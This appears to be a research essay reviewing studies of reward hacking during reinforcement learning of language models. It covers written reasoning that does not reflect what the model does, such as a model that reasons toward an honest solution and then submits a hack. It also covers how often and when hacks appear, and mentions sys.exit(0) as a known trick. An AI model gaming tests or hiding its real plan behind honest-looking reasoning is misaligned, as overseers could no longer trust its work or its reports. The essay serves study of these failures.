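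The reasoning a model writes before its answer may also be a poor guide to its plan. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this text can resemble human thought without explaining how the model reached its answer. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained networks to solve mazes, using records of the steps a standard search algorithm had taken. They then trained other networks on mazes paired with records from different mazes. The second group solved new mazes about as well or better, although the steps they wrote were nonsense. RL improved their solutions further, while the steps remained mostly invalid.

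Those networks were trained on mazes rather than a large body of human writing, so the result may not carry over to a model like o3. But in another experiment, language models trained on wrong intermediate steps with correct final answers did better than models trained on correct steps.

RL can also push the written reasoning away from ordinary language. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which went through RL without first learning from examples of readable reasoning, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek added training and filtering to make the reasoning of the released model, R1, easier to read, and Kambhampati and colleagues say that this reduced its accuracy. They expect reasoning to become less readable as developers do more RL that rewards only the final answer. This is plausible, but R1-Zero's reasoning departs only mildly from ordinary language, since bilingual people mix languages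 too.

Keeping a model's reasoning close to its original style doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will describe what the model does. Golechha and colleagues compared RL runs with and without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the stronger penalty, a model more often wrote reasoning aimed at an honest solution and then submitted a hack. They compared very few runs and don't claim that the penalty caused this. But if it did, someone who read only the reasoning would think the model was behaving more like an honest programmer than it was. For this question, the submitted code is better evidence than the reasoning.

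### What would tell the two pictures apart?

The two pictures make different predictions about which hacks RL will find:

| Question | If plans come mostly from human text | If plans resemble a draw from everything that works |
|---|---|---|
| How likely was the hack before RL? | Hacks that were already fairly likely take over first | The pretrained model's probabilities say little about which hacks take over |
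| How much do hacks vary between runs? | The same few hacks recur, mostly ones programmers know about | They vary widely if the draw is even, or the shortest ones recur if the draw favours short plans |
| What happens with more RL? | Familiar hacks become more common | More and more hacks have no counterpart in human writing |

Researchers have partly tested the prediction about likelihood. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models that had read the documents about hacking learned to hack sooner and more reliably. Golechha and colleagues found that a model learned to hack soonest when prompted to hack and latest when prompted not to. So text that makes a hack more likely at the start of RL seems to help the model learn it.

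However, a model's initial hacking rate is not enough to predict when hacking will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 RL runs on programming problems with two known loopholes, and noted when hacks first made up at least half of a model's attempts. Some models that hacked more often at the start reached this point later than models that hacked less. Repeated runs with the same settings also reached it at different times.

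Chance alone could produce some of this variation, because RL can't reward a hack until the model tries it. If each attempt has probability p of being a hack, the chance of at least one hack in G attempts at a problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ

With p = 0.1 percent, this is about 1.6 percent for 16 attempts and 6.2 percent for 64. Deng and colleagues did find that hacking began sooner with more attempts per problem, and also when training moved from easy problems to hard ones.

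They then built a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or anything else for each problem. At each step, it strengthens or weakens the existing tendencies and adds some new change. After learning from ten runs of a smaller model, it predicted the median point at which hacking took over in a larger one, with an average error of 11.3 percent. An estimate from five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5 percent. So the timing of hacking can be fairly regular even though the starting rate doesn't determine it. But the simulator puts all hacks in one category, so it can't show whether they were familiar or strange.

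Rewarding a model for resembling good examples can also limit hacking, at least in a small test. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a second network to distinguish a model's answers to arithmetic puzzles from demonstrations, and gave the model extra reward for answers that looked like demonstrations. Hacking remained rare, even though 10 percent of the demonstrations contained hacks.

The paper suggests that once hacking becomes common, the second network learns to treat a hack as a sign that the model wrote the answer. For example, if half of the model's answers were hacks and the network received equal numbers of answers and demonstrations, a hack would have a one in six chance of being a demonstration. The model would lose reward for hacking too often, even if its hacks looked exactly like those in the demonstrations.

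None of these experiments properly tests how much hacks vary between runs, or whether they become stranger with more RL. Researchers usually planted the loopholes and often described them to the model, which limited what it could find. They mostly counted hacks without classifying them. Golechha and colleagues trained some models for longer and saw a few lose nearly all their reward, then learn to hack again more robustly, but couldn't explain why.

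A better test would leave a programming environment open to many hacks without mentioning any of them. Some would be short tricks that nobody writes about, and others would be longer but familiar to programmers. Researchers could train the same pretrained model many times and record which hacks appeared early and late in each run. If human text guides the search, the familiar hacks should appear more often than expected from their length. If the search mainly favours short plans, the obscure tricks should be more common. Recurring hacks alone would not distinguish between these explanations, because both kinds of search would repeatedly find a hack that is short and well known, such as sys.exit(0).
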